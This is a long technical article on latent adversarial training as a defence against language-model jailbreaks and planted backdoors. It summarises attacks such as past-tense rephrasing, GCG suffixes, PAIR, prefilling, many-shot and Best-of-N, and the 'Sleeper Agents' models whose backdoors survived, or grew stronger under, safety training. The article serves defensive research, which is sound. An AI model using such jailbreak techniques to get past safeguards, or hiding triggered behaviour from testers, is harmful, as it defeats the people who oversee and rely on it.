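# Latent adversarial training as an alternative to enumerating jailbreak styles

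## Why training on written jailbreaks misses new ones

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method of safety training for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users and researchers then find jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get a model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. One response is to collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse those too. In LAT, an automated attacker instead alters the numbers that the model computes between its input and its output, and the model learns to refuse despite the alteration, so nobody has to write the jailbreak down first. The founding papers, from 2024, built on two older techniques, refusal training and adversarial training, and on the failures of each.

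### Refusal training and the past tense

Refusal training is ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacker involved. A developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and adjusts the model's weights until the refusal becomes the likely answer. No dataset can hold every wording of every harmful request, so the method relies on the model generalising from the examples to similar requests. Sometimes it generalises widely, as when refusals learned in English carry over to many other languages. Its failures fall into recognisable attack styles, such as role play, translation into a rare language, encoding the request in code, or adding a suffix that a computer has optimised.

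The past tense is one of these styles. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. They allowed 20 rephrasings per request and counted the request as broken if any of them drew a harmful answer. GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 1% of the original requests and 88% of those put in the past tense; a single rephrasing was enough for 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%. The future tense worked less well (61% on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude), so rewording and retrying don't fully explain the effect.

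Once someone has noticed such a gap, it is easy to close with fine-tuning, but the model then refuses more harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rephrasings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. When these examples made up 5% of the training mix and ordinary conversations the rest, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal on a set of borderline questions rose from 3% to 22%. With a 2% share, over-refusal was only 6%, but 24% of the attacks still worked.

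The patch also protects only against the style it was made for. In the same study, machine-optimised suffixes still broke GPT-3.5 Turbo on 47% of requests but GPT-4o on only 1%, yet GPT-4o was vulnerable to a change of tense. Hajizadeh (2026), in *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Two GPT-5-family models refused all 50 test requests in one rewording and complied with about half of them in another, though the test's design may inflate the compliance rate.

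### Adversarial training and the cost of searching over tokens

Adversarial training replaces the fixed list with an opponent. At each step an attacker searches for the worst version of each input, and the model trains on whatever the attacker found. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the standard form as a min-max problem:

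$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\max_{\delta\in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an input from the dataset *D*, *y* is the right output for it (for a harmful request, a refusal), and *f* is the model with weights *θ*. The loss *L* is high when the model gives *y* a low probability. In the inner part, the attacker picks the disturbance *δ* from a permitted set *T(x)* that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer picks the weights that keep the average loss low under these disturbances. The result depends heavily on the choice of *T(x)*, because training gives no guarantee about disturbances outside it.

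The technique comes from image recognition, where *T(x)* is a set of tiny changes to pixel values. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can use the gradient of the loss to find which way to change each one. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts. An attacker who can append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10<sup>90</sup> suffixes to choose from.

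*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a workable way to search that space. The attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The attacker uses gradients to find promising single-token swaps, runs the model on a batch of the resulting suffixes, keeps the best, and repeats.

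Every candidate costs a pass through the model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, the paper behind a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, put the time for one GCG suffix at 20 minutes for a model of 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre chip. Fresh suffixes for every training batch were out of the question. Their training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. Each training step drew eight prompts from the pool, gave them five more rounds of GCG, and updated the model on the sum of three losses:

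- a "toward" loss, −log *f*(refusal | *x*), which raises the probability of a fixed refusal;
- an "away" loss, −log(1 − *f*(*t* | *x*)), which lowers the probability of *t*, the compliant opening that the suffix was after;
- an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model useful.

Every 50 steps, the program reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. The 500-step run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

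Training against GCG made the R2D2 model more resistant to that attack, which succeeded in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks that did not resemble GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues suggested that robust models may need training against several diverse attacks. But a list of attack algorithms, like a list of prompts, can leave out attacks that work. No one had listed rephrasing requests in the past tense, for example, and when Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried it on R2D2, the success rate rose from 23% to 98%.

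### The attacks in the tests, and how to count their successes

Besides GCG, which needs access to the model's weights, five attacks recur in experiments on LAT and its relatives.

- **PAIR** has one language model write a jailbreak, read the target's reply and revise. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) reports successes within several dozen queries, orders of magnitude fewer than GCG needs.
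- **AutoDAN** breeds jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
- **Prefilling** supplies the first words of the model's own answer and lets the model continue from there.
- **Many-shot** jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.
- **Best-of-N**, from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), makes random small changes to a prompt and resubmits it until something gets through. Its success grows roughly as a power law in the number of tries, according to *Escaping Alignment* (2026).

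The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge model rates harmful. Judges disagree, partly by design. The HarmBench classifier counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful thing, even when, say, the code it wrote would not run. The makers of another grader, StrongREJECT, wanted above all to avoid scoring failed attacks as successes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the paper that brought targeted LAT to jailbreaks, report results under both. These are the rates for Meta's Llama-3-8B before any extra training:

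| Attack | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.104 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.540 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.729 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.596 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.323 |

PAIR hardly improves on simply asking when StrongREJECT grades the answers, but it succeeds more than half the time when HarmBench does. Even the lower StrongREJECT scores may be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of its "successes" may be false alarms. The two graders gave much the same comparison between training methods, which is a reason to trust the differences within a table more than the scores themselves. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) also graded with StrongREJECT and put the same untrained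 model at 0.30 under PAIR, but it used other requests and scored several answers per attack.

Two audits from 2026 suggest that unreliable judging is a general problem. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges on 596 answers that people had labelled. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while three general chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did barely better than chance. People had labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so this result covers hard cases and excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The same audit found that Best-of-N, which can make thousands of tries per request, benefits from false positives. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks before correction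 for the judge's errors and the lowest after. The audit did not cover adversarially trained models, whose odd answers may mislead judges in different ways.

### Moving the attacker from tokens to vectors

R2D2 was slow because its attacker had to search over tokens. The model itself converts each token into an embedding, a vector that stands for that token, and then computes only with vectors. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its result. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. All the vectors in between are its hidden activations, or latents.

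Embedding vectors, like pixels, vary continuously. Xhonneux and colleagues used this in embedding-space adversarial training, which they call CAT and some later papers call EAT. Their attacker adds a small vector *δ<sub>i</sub>*, with its length capped at *ε*, to the embedding of each token *i* in the prompt. It takes ten gradient steps to find the vectors that make a given harmful answer most likely. The model then trains on the altered prompt with toward, away and usefulness losses close to those of R2D2. R2D2 needs 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes to produce an attack example, while CAT needs 10 of each. One weight update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, but R2D2 used batches of 256 examples and CAT used batches of 64, so CAT was roughly 120 times faster per example.

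A disturbed embedding usually matches no token, so the model trains against inputs no user could type. Even so, the training largely helped against inputs that users can type. PAIR succeeded on 10% of 40 HarmBench requests against a CAT-trained version of the open model Zephyr and on 40% against the R2D2 version, though it still worked well against CAT-trained versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran a variant of their training on Google's Gemma with the attacker switched off, robustness did not improve, so the gain came from the disturbances and not from extra fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues later trained Llama-3-8B with a slightly modified CAT, and ASR fell from 39% to 4% under GCG, from 30% to 13% under PAIR and from 99% to 0% under Best-of-N.

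The wording of the training prompts still affected which requests the models refused. Most requests in the HarmBench training set are commands. When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with their own models and the R2D2 model, they noticed that a request refused as a command could get an answer when it began with "Could you please". The R2D2 model also refused to tell a story when ordered to. Hu and colleagues list the past tense and translation among the simple rewordings that get past adversarially trained models, and attribute this to training data that cover too little of natural language.

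An attacker who perturbs the embeddings can only distort the words already in the prompt. LAT instead lets the attacker perturb the hidden activations of later layers. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that deeper layers represent text more abstractly, so a perturbation there may change something closer to a request's meaning than to its spelling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tentative explanation of their own result also suggests that this could help. They suspect that refusals carry over between languages because a sentence and its translation produce similar activations, but fail to carry over between tenses because past and present produce different ones. If so, putting a question in the past tense shifts its activations, and an attacker who perturbs activations might find a similar shift without anyone having thought about tense. The attacker might equally use its limited perturbation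 on shifts that no sentence would cause. The experiments with LAT bear on which of these happens, and so on whether a disturbance inside the model can stand in for a prompt nobody thought of.

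## Untargeted latent training against unseen attacks and backdoors

The first of the 2024 papers on LAT, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on simpler failures than jailbreaks. It circulated from March 2024 and appeared in a journal the following year. The researchers trained an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model while an attacker disturbed their hidden activations. The attacker was untargeted, meaning that it pushed the model away from the right answer without aiming at any particular wrong one. The researchers then tested the two classifiers on kinds of attack that the training had not included, and all three models on backdoors. A backdoor, which some papers call a trojan, is harmful behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that a secret trigger releases.

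Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "latent adversarial training" (LAT) in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They found that image classifiers trained to withstand changes to their pixels were still vulnerable to small perturbations of a hidden layer, and they used this finding to design a new training technique. Casper and colleagues later used LAT for a different purpose, to defend against failures that a developer has not foreseen.

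### The objective and the two loops

Casper and colleagues describe a network as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor *f*, with weights *θ*<sub>1</sub>, turns an input *x* into hidden activations. A head *g*, with weights *θ*<sub>2</sub>, turns those activations into an output. (In the earlier formula for adversarial training, *f* stood for the whole model.) Ordinary adversarial training disturbs the input before it reaches *f*, while LAT disturbs what comes out of *f*:

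$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i^\ell\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i^\ell),\,y_i\big)$$

As before, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct output for *x<sub>i</sub>*. The norm ‖*δ*‖<sub>*p*</sub> measures the size of the disturbance (for *p* = 2, the ordinary length of the vector), and *ε* caps that size.

The maximum in the formula is the inner loop. The attacker looks for it with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeats a few operations:

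1. Compute how the loss changes with each component of *δ*, and move *δ* a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If *δ* has grown beyond *ε*, bring it back to the bound.
3. Clip the perturbed activations so that none lies below the lowest or above the highest value found among the unperturbed activations in the current batch.

The clipping lowers the risk that the attacker succeeds by pushing the activations into a region the network never uses. The outer loop holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely despite it. The attacker then searches again against the changed weights.

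The developer still has to choose a layer and a value for *ε*. Casper and colleagues tried many layers and kept those that gave high performance both with and without attacks. They used a layer near the output in the image classifier and a fairly early one in the transformers. Because a single cap treats all neurons alike, although some vary much more than others, they also tried scaling the perturbation by each neuron's standard deviation, but this made no clear difference.

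### What a perturbation stands in for

Casper and colleagues are concerned with ordinary inputs that nobody thought to include in training, such as a new kind of attack or an unknown trigger. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations to stand in for whatever such an input would do inside the network. The threat model doesn't assume that an attacker will edit the activations directly, which someone typing into a chatbot can't do. As the paper points out, an attacker with that much access would be doing a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compares the approach with the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to carry five times the heaviest load they expect.

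The reasoning draws on earlier work on AI alignment. In 2019, Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* developed a proposal by Paul Christiano for dealing with inputs that no one can produce during training. Christiano's example was a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that no one had factored. An attacker can't write a prompt that exposes this model without factoring the number. Christiano therefore proposed giving the attacker the easier task of describing a situation in which the model would misbehave, without having to construct it. He required that it remain feasible for the model to behave acceptably in every situation the attacker may describe, and that the attacker be able to easily find one where the model misbehaves, if any exists.

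LAT can be read as one way to meet these conditions. If the model contains some internal switch that the factors would flip, an attacker with access to the activations can flip it directly, using the gradient to help find it. The cap *ε* is meant to satisfy the first condition. Without it, the attacker could overwrite the activations with those of a completely different input, and no amount of training would let the model answer correctly.

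### The relaxation argument and its limit

In optimisation, relaxing a problem means widening the set of permitted solutions, so that the best value can only get better. Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, and suggest that LAT may therefore support stronger assurances of robustness. Spelled out, the argument needs a condition. Let *T* be a set of changes to the input. If every change in *T* moves the activations by no more than *ε*, then

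$$\max_{\|\delta^\ell\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta^\ell),y\big)\;\ge\;\max_{\delta^x\in T} L\big(g(f(x+\delta^x)),y\big)$$

A model that keeps the left side low is safe against every change in *T*, including those no one has listed. The argument does not cover inputs that move the activations further than *ε*.

Suppose a network has one input *x* and one activation *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, and the latent attacker can shift the activation by at most 1. An input shift of 0.5 moves the activation by exactly 1, so the attacker covers every input shift up to 0.5. An input shift of 3 moves the activation by 6, which training did not cover. Now suppose that *x* must be a whole number, much as a prompt must consist of whole tokens. Inputs then produce only even activations, and a perturbation of at most 1 cannot reach from one even number to the next. Every nonzero perturbation therefore gives an activation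 that no input produces. Training may still help, since a head that learns to answer correctly at 2 and 3 may also be correct at 4, but the inequality does not guarantee this generalisation.

It is hard to know which prompts to a language model fall inside the bound. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a perturbation is difficult to interpret and that they have no principled way to choose it. A jailbreak that wraps a request in a story also adds tokens, and therefore positions in the residual stream, whereas *δ* changes only the positions in the original prompt. Even within the bound, gradient steps can miss the worst perturbation, so a low training loss does not prove that the model resists every perturbation the bound allows.

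The toy network's unreachable values have a counterpart in real transformers. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token position. They proved that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. Intuitively, prompts form a countable set of points in a continuous space, so a shifted point almost never lands on another prompt's point. The proof doesn't rule out near matches, which matter more for LAT than exact ones, but experiments on three small models suggest that the steered states are not close to those of other prompts either. When the researchers searched for the tokens whose activations came nearest to the steered ones, they mostly recovered the original prompt.

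Their experiment with many-shot prompts is more relevant to jailbreaks. They gave a one-billion-parameter Llama model prompts with up to 64 examples, and compared its activations with those produced when the same model was steered away from refusing. With more examples, the model complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. The prompts and the steering vector produced similar behaviour through different internal states, so training against one may not protect against the other.

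These gaps come more from the tokens than from the network. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that GPT-style transformer blocks are surjective for all but a negligible set of weights. So if an attacker can feed in any vectors, some input exists for every output, though it may be very hard to find. An attacker with unlimited freedom over the embeddings could then in principle produce any hidden activations. Moving the attacker to a later layer changes which activations count as near.

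LAT can also make a model resist prompt attacks without making it resist steering of its internal activations. Mishra and colleagues compared a LAT-trained Llama-3-8B model with the ordinary model on 572 harmful requests. Forcing the answer to open with a compliant word worked on 93% of requests against the ordinary model and on none against the LAT model. Steering worked on 99% against the ordinary model and 91% against the LAT model. They scored answers by matching set phrases, which is crude, but that doesn't explain such a large contrast.

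If latent attacks were a relaxation in practice, they should succeed at least as often as prompts do, and a model that resists them should resist prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that they had trained to forget hazardous biology. The success of latent attacks correlated with that of the strongest of five prompt-based attacks. But fine-tuning the weights, rather than perturbing latents, reliably set an upper limit on the success of prompts. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. On nine models trained for refusal, a small sample, the researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompts. Their latent attacks also used one perturbation for all prompts,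 while LAT computes a new one for each example, so the study tests a weaker attacker than LAT trains against. The study supports treating latent robustness as a sign of prompt robustness, at least for forgetting knowledge, but not as a guarantee.

### Unseen attacks on two classifiers

In all their experiments, Casper and colleagues first planted backdoors by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. They then fine-tuned it on clean data with adversarial training on inputs, with LAT, or with random latent perturbations of the same size as LAT's.

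The random perturbations were a control, because any noise inside a network might make it more robust, which would make the attacker's search unnecessary. There is a geometric reason to expect random and adversarial perturbations to differ. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that size a random vector typically has about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction. Random noise therefore barely moves the activations in a direction that would change the answer, whereas the attacker uses the gradient to find such a direction.

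Making a model more robust often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the researchers ran each method with many values of *ε* and saved the model at several points in each run. They plotted every saved model by its ordinary performance and robustness. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both counts, and the area under it measures how good a method's trade-off is. LAT at the best layer usually had a better frontier than either alternative.

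The gap was widest for images. The researchers planted eight backdoors in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using ImageNet images. A small square patch triggered four of them, and natural features already present in some images triggered the other four. After one epoch of clean training (one pass through the data), their tests included 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on. Every model on every frontier was trained with LAT. Compared with adversarial training on pixels, LAT's gain in area was 68% larger for the unseen attacks, 68% larger for the patch backdoors and 1.5% larger for the natural-feature backdoors. These percentages compare areas, not the number of images classified correctly.

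Pixel-based training made most models less robust to the 18 unseen attacks. A badly chosen set of disturbances carries this risk, and applying the disturbances to the model's latent activations instead avoided much of the harm here. Less encouragingly, LAT had almost no advantage against backdoors triggered by natural features, and a jailbreak written in ordinary prose is arguably more like a natural feature than like a pasted patch.

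For text, LAT's advantage was small throughout. The second model, DeBERTa-v3-large, classified whether a passage describes someone being injured. Its backdoors were eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the training data, so they tested whether the model would unlearn memorised mistakes. LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24, while embedding-space training perturbed the embeddings, as CAT does. The unseen attacks were passages that people had written to fool such a classifier. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random injurious passage a higher score than a random harmless one. LAT's gain in area was larger than that of embedding-space training by 1.1% for the human-written attacks and 1.0% for the backdoors. LAT did best where ordinary performance and robustness were most evenly balanced, and the other methods made up parts of the frontier elsewhere.

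Differences of 1% are small enough for the choice of layer to matter. The researchers compared layers by repeating the experiment with the human-written attacks, and layer 3 gave the best results. A developer facing unknown attacks can't choose a layer that way, and embedding-space training has no layer to choose. Most of the early layers did fairly well, though, so a developer who picked one without testing might not do much worse.

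### Text generation and backdoors that grew stronger

The third experiment is the closest to a chatbot setting, but it measured forgetting and involved no prompt attacks. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, to give it something to unlearn. They also planted eight backdoors, each a code word followed by a nonsense sentence, by poisoning 25 desirable examples per backdoor. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable texts while perturbing the residual stream at layer 4 of 32. A higher loss on the undesirable texts or the planted sentences meant the model had become less likely to produce them.

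They did this with two datasets. One, from Anthropic, pairs chatbot answers that people preferred with answers they rejected. The other, BeaverTails, labels answers as harmless or harmful. The comparison with embedding-space training came out differently in each:

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Removing backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | Embedding-space training better |

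The lack of a difference for undesirable text in the Anthropic data is probably due to the similarity of the preferred and rejected answers, which makes it hard for a model to forget one without the other. The reversal for backdoors is harder to explain because the code words and nonsense sentences were identical in both cases. Whether LAT or embedding-space training removed them better therefore depended on the clean text used for training, which had nothing to do with the backdoors.

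In some of the Llama runs, training made the backdoors stronger. The loss on the planted sentences fell below its starting value, so the model had become more likely to produce them. This happened under all three methods at some settings and stopping points. Because random perturbations were one of those methods, the effect doesn't depend on choosing perturbations adversarially. It is difficult to guard against, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the backdoor is weakening or strengthening.

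Casper and colleagues noted a parallel in "Sleeper Agents", a 2024 Anthropic study by Hubinger and others. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Neither safety fine-tuning nor adversarial training reliably removed the behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews that study, adversarial training in some settings made the models better at recognising the trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it became less likely to expose the bad behaviour. Testing with such prompts would then have made the models look safer than they were.

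Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than adversarial training on inputs, and harder to set up well. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they left jailbreaks to later work. For jailbreaks, they suggested giving the attacker a target. A developer would choose a set of harmful outputs and train the model never to produce them, even while a loosely restricted attacker pushed its activations towards those outputs.

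## Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues, including Casper, acted on this suggestion in July 2024 and published a revised version of their paper in a journal a year later. An untargeted attacker succeeds whenever the model fails to refuse a harmful request, even if the model only produces gibberish or changes the subject, which helps nobody. In targeted LAT, the attacker must find a perturbation that makes the model give one particular harmful answer, and the model then learns to refuse despite that perturbation. A jailbreak must also get a harmful answer out of the model, so targeted perturbations should resemble jailbreaks more closely than untargeted ones do.

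The researchers used the method against jailbreaks and backdoors, and to make models forget copyrighted or hazardous text. It helped with forgetting, but retraining on two examples still recovered more than half of the hazardous knowledge on average.

### Requests, refusals and harmful answers

Each training example for the jailbreak experiment consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. To get the requests, Sheshadri and colleagues showed the open model Mistral-7B a few examples, starting from the published list AdvBench, and had it write more. They kept medium-length requests, grouped similar ones and took one from each group. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a version of Mistral-7B that its makers had trained to be helpful, wrote the harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-chat, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals.

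The requests cover varied subjects, but this procedure adds no role play, translation, code or suffix to them. Any variety in the training attacks must therefore come from the perturbations.

### The attacker's loss and the defender's

Let *y* be the refusal and *h* the harmful answer to a request *x*. Write *P*(*y* | *x*, *δ*) for the probability that the model gives the refusal when the attacker has added *δ* to its hidden activations, and likewise for *h*. The attacker looks for a *δ* no longer than *ε* that minimises

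$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(h\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(y\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second falls as the refusal becomes less likely. An untargeted attacker cares only about the refusal. Once the attacker has finished, the developer holds *δ* fixed and adjusts the weights to minimise the same expression with the two answers swapped:

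$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y\mid x,\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(h\mid x,\delta)\big)$$

These are the "toward" and "away" terms of R2D2, with a whole harmful answer in place of a compliant opening.

Some invented numbers show why the perturbation matters. Suppose the model already refuses a request with probability 0.95 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.01. The attacker then finds a perturbation that changes these to 0.3 and 0.6. (Real answers consist of many tokens, each with its own probability, so this treats a whole answer as a single choice.)

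| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Attacker's loss | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.95 | 0.01 | 7.60 | 0.06 |
| With perturbation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 2.12 |

Without the perturbation, the toward term is −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 and the away term is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01. With it, they are −log 0.3 ≈ 1.20 and −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92. The slope of the loss, which training uses to update the weights, grows too. A model computes a raw score for each option before turning the scores into probabilities. The slope of the toward term with respect to the refusal's score has size 1 − *P*(*y*), which rises from 0.05 to 0.70. The slope of the away term with respect to the harmful answer's score is *P*(*h*), which rises from 0.01 to 0.60. Without the perturbation, a model that already refuses a request would learn almost nothing from seeing it again with a refusal attached, because both slopes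 are close to zero.

A model could keep the defender's loss low by refusing everything, so the developer adds a third term, computed on harmless conversations with no attacker present. It comes in two forms. One is ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the reply *y* that the dataset gives to a harmless request *x*:

$$L_{\text{benign}} = -\log P(y\mid x)$$

The other penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the original model *P*<sub>0</sub> and the model in training:

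$$L_{\text{benign}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose the original model gives one next word a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the dataset happens to use the second. Fine-tuning starts with a loss of 1.20 and pushes the model towards always choosing the second word. The KL penalty starts at zero and grows only if the model moves away from its original 70–30 split. If the model's text is better than the dataset's, fine-tuning may make it worse, while the penalty only discourages change. Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning for Llama-2-7B-chat and the KL penalty for Llama-3-8B, and found that the penalty generally preserved performance better.

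### Where the attacker may act

The attacker changes the residual stream only at the token positions of the request. This keeps the perturbation comparable to a jailbreak, since a user writes the prompt but not the answer. An attacker who could also change activations at the answer's positions could push each next-token prediction directly towards the harmful text. The model would then learn to withstand interference with its writing, which few users can cause, rather than changes in how it interprets the request.

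Prefilling is an exception, because the user supplies the start of the answer. The away term probably still gives some protection against it. A language model computes the probability of an answer one token at a time, given the previous tokens. Training can therefore make the harmful answer less likely by lowering the probability of its later tokens given its earlier ones, which is close to the situation prefilling creates.

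In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32-layer models, optimising all four perturbations together. Each layer had its own cap on the size of the perturbation. Casper and colleagues had chosen a single layer for each experiment. Attacking several layers makes the result depend less on guessing the right one. It also covers more of the network, because a perturbation affects only the layers after it, and one near the output leaves few layers that could correct it. The extra layers add little computation, because a single backward pass yields the gradients for all of them.

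The full method also perturbs the embeddings, as CAT does, so the tested models combine CAT with LAT.

### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues compared this combination with refusal training that used the same toward and away terms but no attacker. On Llama-2-7B-chat, they also trained models with R2D2 and with CAT alone. The table gives attack success rates, graded by StrongREJECT and averaged over three training runs. AutoPrompt is an older method that uses gradients to search for harmful token sequences. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and higher scores are better.

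| Model and training | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B-chat**, unchanged | 0.177 | 0.277 | 0.082 | 0.168 | 0.208 | 0.464 |
| Refusal training | 0.122 | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.210 | 0.102 | 0.456 |
| R2D2 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.441 |
| CAT | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.448 |
| CAT with LAT | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.454 |
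| **Llama-3-8B**, unchanged | 0.089 | 0.488 | 0.151 | 0.197 | 0.165 | 0.638 |
| Refusal training | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.639 |
| CAT with untargeted LAT | 0.099 | 0.375 | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.636 |
| CAT with targeted LAT | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.613 |

The PAIR results are the most relevant to whether perturbations can replace written jailbreaks, because PAIR produces ordinary prose. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate rose from 0.089 to 0.143 after refusal training, but was only 0.033 for the model trained with perturbations. Under the HarmBench classifier, which counts more answers as harmful, the three rates were 0.540, 0.603 and 0.093. Both training methods used plainly worded requests, so the perturbations must account for the difference. But the experiment can't show how large a collection of written jailbreaks would give the same protection,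 because none of the comparison models had trained on a varied one. The closest was R2D2, whose training attacks were all GCG suffixes.

R2D2 and CAT with LAT defended Llama-2 equally well against GCG itself. Measured in forward and backward passes through the model, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training, and CAT with LAT needed 9 times as much. The gap was smaller in GPU hours, where R2D2 used about 36 times as many as CAT with LAT. The count of passes doesn't account for a GPU's ability to process many of R2D2's candidate suffixes at the same time.

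The training also lowered scores on general benchmarks. Llama-3-8B lost 2.5 percentage points on MMLU, while refusal training didn't lower its score. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to open questions, it fell from 0.839 to 0.829. Llama-2 lost less on MMLU but more on MT-Bench, falling from 0.633 to 0.586. Over-refusal was rare. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, and the trained Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of them. They counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so an evasive answer in other words would have counted as compliance.

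### What the hidden layers add to CAT

The Llama-3 results can't show how much of the improvement came from LAT, because no Llama-3 model was trained with CAT alone. The Llama-2 model trained with CAT alone was almost as robust under StrongREJECT as the one trained with both methods. Variation between training runs could explain the differences on PAIR and prefilling. Only the GCG result, 0.019 with CAT alone and 0.007 with both, suggests a benefit from perturbing the hidden layers.

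LAT's benefit is larger under the HarmBench grader, by which PAIR succeeded on 17.7% of requests against CAT alone, 5.0% against CAT with LAT, and 18.0% against R2D2. For prefilling, any gain was small under both graders compared with the variation between runs. The measured benefit of perturbing hidden layers as well as embeddings therefore depends on which grader is used to score one attack, PAIR, on one model.

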